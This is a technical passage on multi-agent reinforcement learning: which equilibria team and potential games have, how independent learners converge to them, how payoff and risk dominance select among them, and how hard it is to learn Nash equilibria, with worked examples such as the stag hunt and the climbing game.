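Suppose a joint policy $\pi$ is not optimal. Then in some state $s$ there is a joint action $a$ that would improve it:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)>V^\pi(s).$$

Only one agent has a choice in state $s$, so it can make this change alone. All agents have the same values, so the change benefits that agent. Therefore $\pi$ is not a perfect equilibrium.

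The proof also shows that when agents choose simultaneously, an inefficient perfect equilibrium must have at least one state where an improvement requires two or more agents to change their actions at the same step. A perfect equilibrium cannot be inefficient only because agents would need to change their actions in different states. Suppose agent 1 must open a gate before agent 2 can walk through it to a reward. In a perfect equilibrium, agent 2 walks through if the gate is open, so agent 1 has a reason to open it.

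Identical rewards are essential here. The keep-or-send game is turn-based, but its only stationary perfect equilibrium gives both players less than they would get if player 1 always sent and player 2 always kept.

Any team game becomes turn-based if the agents choose in a fixed order and each sees the earlier choices. Bertsekas does this by adding intermediate states that record the choices so far, with no reward or discounting between them. In the two-state game, suppose agent 2 sees agent 1's choice. If agent 1 has moved, agent 2 gets 18 by moving and at most $0.9\times18=16.2$ by staying. In a perfect equilibrium, agent 2 therefore moves if agent 1 has, so both agents move.

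Having the agents choose one at a time makes the state space much larger. With ten agents and five actions each, every original state becomes 2,441,406 states, one for each partial list of choices. To avoid computing values for all of them, Bertsekas's policy iteration works only with policies for the original states, so it guarantees only agent-by-agent optimality.

Knowing the earlier choices also prevents agents from spoiling each other's improvements. In another example by Bertsekas, two agents share a cost of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. If both start at 0, either agent can remove the cost by switching alone, but the cost doubles if both switch at once. If agent 2 sees that agent 1 has switched, it stays at 0.

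### Mistakes in states that play never reaches

Taking turns guarantees an optimal result only if the equilibrium is perfect. Suppose agent 1 can end the game for a reward of 1, or pass to agent 2 for no reward. Agent 2 then ends the game by choosing a reward of either 10 or 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, passing and then taking the 10 is worth 9.

The policies "agent 1 finishes" and "agent 2 takes 0" are a Nash equilibrium from the starting state. Agent 1 would get nothing by passing, and agent 2 can't change the outcome because it never gets to choose. The team gets 1 because agent 2 would make a mistake if agent 1 passed.

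The market-entry game had the same logical structure, but the incumbent benefited from its threat of a price war, whereas nobody benefits here. This is not a perfect equilibrium, because Agent 2 would take the 10 if play reached it.

The turn-based version of the two-state game can also have an inefficient equilibrium. If agent 2 stays whatever agent 1 does, agent 1 does best by staying too, and the team gets 10 instead of 18. These policies form a Nash equilibrium from the low state, but only because agent 2 never has to act after agent 1 has moved.

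One remedy is to give every state a positive probability of being the starting state. An agent that could gain by changing its policy in some state would then also gain on average, so every Nash equilibrium would be perfect. In a turn-based team game, every Nash equilibrium would also be optimal. When agents choose simultaneously, a perfect equilibrium can still be inefficient. In the two-state game, for example, it is a perfect equilibrium for both agents to choose to stay.

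### Choosing an equilibrium by payoff or by risk

When a game has several equilibria, predicting which one the agents will play requires a further rule. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two such rules in the 1980s. Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium that is better for everyone than the others. Risk dominance compares two equilibria by how much each player would lose by deviating alone, and selects the one with the larger product of losses.

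The stag hunt is the standard example of a conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 regardless, and one who hunts a stag alone gets 0. Both hunting the stag is payoff dominant. Both hunting hares is risk dominant, because the product of the hunters' losses from deviating alone is $3\times3$ there and only $1\times1$ when both hunt the stag. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either should go for the hare, which gives 3 instead of an average of 2. Garrido-Merchán warns that noisy independent learning tends to select the risk-dominant equilibrium when the two criteria conflict.

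This conflict can't arise in a team game with two agents and two actions each. Let the two equilibria pay $a$ and $b$, with $a>b$, and let the two mismatches pay $c$ and $d$. The products of losses are

$$(a-c)(a-d)\ >\ (b-c)(b-d),$$

so the better equilibrium is also risk dominant. If the two hunters shared their catch, they would have 8 between them from the stag, 6 from two hares and 3 from a mismatch, and the stag would win on both criteria. The two-state game agrees with this if we treat "always stay" and "always move" as the only two policies.

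With more agents, the equilibrium with the higher payoff can be the riskier one. Suppose ten agents each choose to move or stay. If all ten move, the team gets 10. Otherwise it gets 0.1 for each agent that stays. All moving and all staying are both equilibria, with payoffs of 10 and 1. An agent that expects the other nine to decide by coin toss gets an average of 0.55 by staying and 0.47 by moving, because all nine move with probability only 1/512. Moving is better only if each of the others moves with a probability above about 0.6.

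With more actions, the answer can depend on how one measures risk. In the climbing game, a direct comparison of the two equilibria favours the one worth 11, because its product of deviation losses is $41\times41$, against $37\times37$ for the one worth 7. But an agent that expects its partner to choose all three actions equally often prefers action 3, and if both agents start there and then improve one at a time, they end up at the equilibrium worth 7. Predicting an outcome from risk therefore requires specifying what the agents believe about each other before they have coordinated.

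Selecting an equilibrium by payoff instead assumes that each agent knows the payoffs and expects the others to know them and to aim for the best equilibrium too. That is reasonable for agents with a common designer, who can simply give them the optimal policy, but less so for agents that learn separately and see only their own rewards.

Even then, selecting by payoff doesn't resolve the penalty game, because two equilibria tie for best. If the agents have no convention and each tosses a coin to choose between actions 1 and 3, their expected payoff in a single round is $(10+k)/2$. Whenever $k$ is below −6, this is less than the 2 they would get at the inferior equilibrium.

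## Which equilibrium independent learners reach

An independent learner adjusts its policy using only the state and its own actions and rewards. If every member of a team learns this way, the team usually settles at an equilibrium, but the starting policies and the learning rule determine whether that equilibrium is good.

### Games with a potential

Most guarantees for independent learners cover Markov potential games, a class somewhat wider than team games. In these games, a single function $\Phi_s(\pi)$, the potential, tracks what any agent gains by changing its policy alone. Suppose the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ because agent $i$ alone switches. Whatever state $s$ play starts from, agent $i$'s gain equals the rise in the potential:

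$$V_i^{\pi'}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)=\Phi_s(\pi')-\Phi_s(\pi).$$

In a team game, the shared value is a potential. In other potential games, the joint policy with the highest potential may not be the best for anyone. The stag hunt has a potential of 1 when both players hunt the stag, 3 when both hunt hares and 0 otherwise. When one player switches alone, the change in potential equals that player's gain. For example, a lone stag hunter gains 3 by switching to hares, and the potential rises from 0 to 3. The potential is highest when both hunt hares, although both would be better off hunting the stag together.

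*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium. The proof starts with a joint policy that maximises the potential, averaged over all starting states. No agent can gain by changing its policy alone, since that would raise the potential. With the other agents' policies fixed, each agent faces an MDP, so it has a deterministic best response. If one agent switches to that response, its value doesn't change, so neither does the potential, and the new joint policy is still a maximum. Repeating this for each agent in turn gives a deterministic equilibrium.

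A Markov game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if each state's matrix game has a potential. In the keep-or-send game, only one player chooses in each state, so that player's reward is a potential for the state. Yet the game has no deterministic perfect equilibrium, so it can't be a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example where the actions don't even affect the immediate rewards. Agent A gets 2 at each step in state 0, and agent B gets 2 at each step in state 1. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state changes if their picks differ, so they are effectively playing matching pennies over the next state.

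If the agents' actions don't affect the transitions, however, a potential in each state gives a potential for the whole game. A Markov potential game can also contain a state where the agents' immediate rewards are opposed. Suppose two agents play matching pennies, and at the next step each gets the other's reward divided by $\gamma$. Their discounted totals are then equal, so they have no conflict overall.

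### Where gradient ascent leads

In independent policy gradient, every agent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its own value fastest:

$$\pi_i\ \leftarrow\ \operatorname{Proj}\big(\pi_i+\eta\,\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i^{\pi}\big).$$

In a potential game, agent $i$'s gradient is also the gradient of the potential with respect to $\pi_i$. The agents therefore climb the potential as if one planner were adjusting all their policies, even though they don't communicate.

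With one agent, this climb ends at an optimal policy if play can start in any state, because a policy that no small change can improve is then optimal. With several agents, this holds only for each agent separately. Where the gradient steps stop, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, so the policies form an equilibrium. But a large change to several agents' policies at once might still raise the potential.

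In the two-state game from the previous section, where two agents stay or move, suppose both initially move with the same probability $p$. If $p$ starts above about 0.092, moving is worth more than staying to each agent, so $p$ rises to 1 and the team gets 18. If $p$ starts below that, $p$ falls to 0 and the team gets 10. From $p=0.05$, the team's value climbs from 9.27 to 10 and stops there.

*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) studies learning through regions of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each equilibrium. We can work these out by hand for the café game. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the two friends choose the good café. If they follow the gradient in very small steps, they end up at the bad café exactly when they start with $x+y<2/11$, which is 1.7% of starting points. If they also lose 100 whenever they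 miss each other, the bad café attracts 46% of starting points. The random equilibrium attracts only the points on the line between the two regions, so learners almost never end up there.

### How fast they get there

Leonardos and colleagues prove that agents with exact gradients reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. While some agent can still gain more than $\varepsilon$, each step raises the potential by at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. The potential is bounded, so this can't go on for longer. The full bound is

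$$\frac{16\,n\,\gamma\,D^2\,|S|\,A\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $A$ is the largest number of actions any agent has and $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential. The mismatch coefficient $D$ measures how much more often play can visit a state than it starts there.

This bound is very loose. In the two-state game, with rewards rescaled so that the largest is 1 and play starting in either state with equal probability, the bound for $\varepsilon=0.1$ is about 40 billion steps. With the step size from the theorem, agents that start by choosing actions uniformly at random reach the optimum in about 10,000 steps.

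Agents who must estimate gradients from play need a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many steps. Each of these agents sometimes picks an action uniformly at random, because the estimates would otherwise become too noisy as some actions became rare.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, changed the update so that agents no longer learn slowly in rarely visited states. The new update drops the gradient's weight on each state and uses only the agent's $Q$ values, averaged over the others' actions. The method still needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. The bound no longer contains the number of states, but it still contains a mismatch coefficient that can grow with that number. With sampled play and values approximated by linear functions,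 the method needs about $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples, even with infinitely many states. The paper also analyses an optimistic version that reaches equilibrium in both team games and two-player zero-sum games, without the players knowing which kind they are playing.

Later papers improved these rates:

- Mao and colleagues reduced the noise in the gradient estimates in 2022. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) gives their rate as $1/\varepsilon^{4.5}$.
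- Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, reached $1/\varepsilon$ with exact values, which matches the single-agent rate. Their agents use natural policy gradient, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential function of its advantage, $Q-V$. The rate applies only after an initial period, and requires a lasting gap between each agent's best and second-best actions.
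- Barakat and colleagues need about $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples from ordinary play, or $1/\varepsilon^4$ with a simulator, and their result extends to convex Markov games with a potential.

Sun and colleagues' bound also grows as $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that any agent gives to its best actions during learning. If the agents have almost stopped playing an action that later becomes best, $c$ is tiny and the bound is very large.

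All these methods hold policies fixed while they collect data or compute values. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) studies agents that update at every step. Each agent sees one realised cost and changes its policy only in the current state. The largest amount that any agent could gain by deviating, averaged over $T$ steps, falls roughly as $T^{-2/15}$, so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps. If the agents hold their policies fixed while sampling, the rate is $T^{-1/4}$. Neither bound contains a mismatch coefficient, but both include a term that does not shrink with time and depends on how much one agent's action can change the next state. The general result is therefore most useful when each agent has little influence on the transitions.

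### Bounds on the quality of the equilibrium

None of these rates says how good the equilibrium is. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, give such a bound for "smooth" games, in which one agent's policy has a limited effect on the others' values. Write $W(\pi)$ for the sum of all agents' values and $\pi^*$ for the joint policy that maximises it. In a smooth game there are constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ such that, for every $\pi$,

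$$\sum_i V_i^{\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}}\ \ge\ \lambda W(\pi^*)-\mu W(\pi).$$

The left-hand side adds up what each agent would get by switching to its part of $\pi^*$ alone. At an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so this sum is at most $W(\pi)$. Rearranging gives

$$W(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,W(\pi^*).$$

The guarantee is weak in games where coordination matters most. In the two-state game with reward $R$ in the high state, always staying is worth 10 and the optimum is worth $9R$, so no choice of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ can guarantee more than $10/(9R)$ of the optimum. With $R=1{,}000$, this is about 0.1%.

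Chen and colleagues also bound the quality of the policies that agents pass through while learning, but only for a variant in which just the agent with the most to gain changes its policy in each round. The agents have to compare their gains to determine which one updates, so they are not fully independent. In tests on a team game with two, three and five agents, ordinary natural policy gradient, in which all agents update at once, reached better equilibria on average than this variant.

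### Learning in the climbing game

The climbing game's best joint action is worth 11, and its other deterministic equilibrium is worth 7. Suppose the row agent first expects its partner to choose uniformly at random, and the agents then take turns playing best responses:

| Change | Reason | Reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 3 | Its average reward is 1.7, against −6.3 and −5.7 for actions 1 and 2 | 1.7 on average |
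| Column plays 3 | 5 is better than 0 | 5 |
| Row plays 2 | 6 is better than 5 or 0 | 6 |
| Column plays 2 | 7 is better than 6 or −30 | 7 |

Neither agent can then improve by changing only its own policy. Each change was the right response to what the partner was doing, or was expected to do, at the time.

Claus and Boutilier ran experiments on this problem in 1998. They compared independent learners with joint-action learners, who see their partner's actions, estimate a value for each joint action, and count how often the partner has chosen each action. Both kinds of learner explored by choosing actions with higher estimated values more often, and explored less over time.

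In a game where two agents get 10 for matching and 0 otherwise, independent learners and joint-action learners both soon coordinated. The independent learners settled on each of the two equilibria in about half of 100 trials. Joint-action learners were only slightly faster. They estimate a value for each joint action, but they then weight these values by how often the partner has played each action, which gives roughly the same averages that independent learners estimate directly.

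In the penalty game, both joint-action learners and independent learners reached an optimal equilibrium less often as the penalty grew. With a penalty of −100, early random play makes both actions that could earn 10 look very bad, so the agents almost always settle for a payoff of 2. Claus and Boutilier therefore proposed optimistic exploration, in which agents give more weight to what an action could earn if the partner cooperated.

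More recent methods have the same difficulty. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested actor-critic methods, which use estimated values to train a policy, on the climbing game with 50 runs per method. Some agents estimated values from their own actions alone, while others had a central critic that used everyone's actions during training. Under either method, the two agents converged to both playing action 3, which is worth 5. The central critic didn't help because, on average, it gives the same policy gradient as the separate critics.

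That outcome isn't even an equilibrium, since the row agent could get 6 by switching to action 2. The agents probably stay there because their policies use a softmax, which makes the gradient for each action proportional to that action's current probability. If the row agent plays action 2 once in 10,000 steps, an advantage of 1 produces a gradient of about 0.0001. The agents can therefore appear to have converged long before they reach an equilibrium.

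### Rules designed to find the optimum

Some learning rules do reach the best equilibrium of a team game, but they need more information, more coordination or much more time. Wang and Sandholm (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, introduced optimal adaptive learning, the first algorithm to do so with probability 1 in every team Markov game. The agents observe one another's actions and learn a value for every joint action in every state. In each state, they play a simplified game in which the joint actions that seem best give a reward of 1 and all others give 0. In the climbing game, the equilibrium with reward 7 now gives 0, as does every joint action that one agent could reach by deviating, so neither agent loses by deviating. If several joint actions are best, the agents choose using random samples of recent play and eventually settle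 on one.

In the method of Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, each agent sees only the state, its own actions and its own costs, so it doesn't need a huge table of joint actions. The agents keep their policies fixed for long phases while they evaluate them, then explore other policies between phases. All agents must follow the same phase schedule, and learning can take a long time because there may be many joint policies to search. Two agents with two actions in each of ten states have $2^{20}$ deterministic joint policies, about a million.

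Log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, uses noise to escape bad equilibria. One agent at a time reconsiders its action and chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is what the option would earn against the others' current actions and $\tau$ is the amount of noise. In a one-state game with potential $\Phi$, the agents eventually spend a share of time proportional to $e^{\Phi/\tau}$ at each joint action. When there is little noise, agents in a team game therefore spend almost all their time at the optimum. In the stag hunt, they mostly hunt hares, because the equilibrium where everyone hunts hares has the higher potential.

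Less noise gives a better long-run result, but the agents take longer to reach it. In the climbing game with $\tau=1$, they spend 97% of the time at the joint action worth 11. To get there from the equilibrium worth 7, they must pass through a joint action worth 0, which takes on the order of $e^7$ steps, or about 1,100. With $\tau=0.5$, the share rises to 99.96%, but the switch takes about $e^{14}$ steps, or 1.2 million.

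Optimistic learners are faster when rewards aren't random. Each agent remembers only the highest reward it has received from each action. In the climbing game, both agents soon find that action 1 can give 11, so both choose it. Random rewards can mislead them. If the joint action with reward 5 instead gave 15 or −5 with equal probability, both agents would remember the 15 and choose action 3.

| Rule | What each agent needs | Main drawback |
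|---|---|---|
| Optimal adaptive learning | The others' actions | A value for every joint action |
| Policy search in phases | Its own costs and a common schedule | Very many joint policies to search |
| Log-linear learning | The reward each of its actions would earn now, and turns to revise | Long waits when noise is low |
| Optimistic learning | Its own rewards | Random rewards can mislead it |

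The one-bit signalling method of Kiremitci and colleagues is another compromise. Agents don't need to see one another's actions, but they must be able to send the signal and must agree on how to use it.

### Rules that always reach an equilibrium

Outside potential games, independent learners may not reach any equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, ask whether any practical rule could reach one in every one-shot game. They consider rules that repeatedly update the players' mixed strategies, and require only that each step be computable in polynomial time. A rule may use the whole payoff table and take exponentially many steps to converge. Even so, nobody has found one that converges to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game.

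Biggar and colleagues conjecture that such a rule exists only if P equals PPAD, in which case a polynomial-time algorithm could find equilibria directly. The hardness of computing equilibria doesn't prove the conjecture, because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might still take a very long time to reach an equilibrium.

An earlier theorem by Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove showed, without any unproven assumption about computation, that in one game with three actions per player, no rule can converge to the equilibria in a certain strong sense. But that game depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost all games lack. Without such ties, a convergent rule always exists, because a rule can pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it from any starting point.

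The difficulty is computing that rule. A single step gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium on a given line. If each step of the rule could also be computed in polynomial time, then so could an equilibrium, and P would equal PPAD.

They also prove that if some rule worked in every game and came with an easily computed score that improved at every step until the players reached an equilibrium, PPAD would equal CLS. Most researchers think CLS is a smaller class, in which case no such score exists for games in general. In a potential game, the potential is such a score, which is why gradient ascent works there.

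The full conjecture may be difficult to prove. Biggar and colleagues show that, if P and PPAD differ, it cannot be proved by the natural approach of assuming that a convergent rule exists, querying its steps at a limited number of points and deducing an equilibrium from the answers. An adversary can answer every query with a tiny step that the questioner could have calculated without asking, and afterwards produce a convergent rule that fits all the answers.

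The conjecture concerns deterministic rules. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) notes that random rules can converge to approximate equilibria with probability 1, even when each player decides its next move separately. For example, players can keep trying new strategies at random and stop once no player can gain much by changing. In a large game, this search may take too long to be useful.
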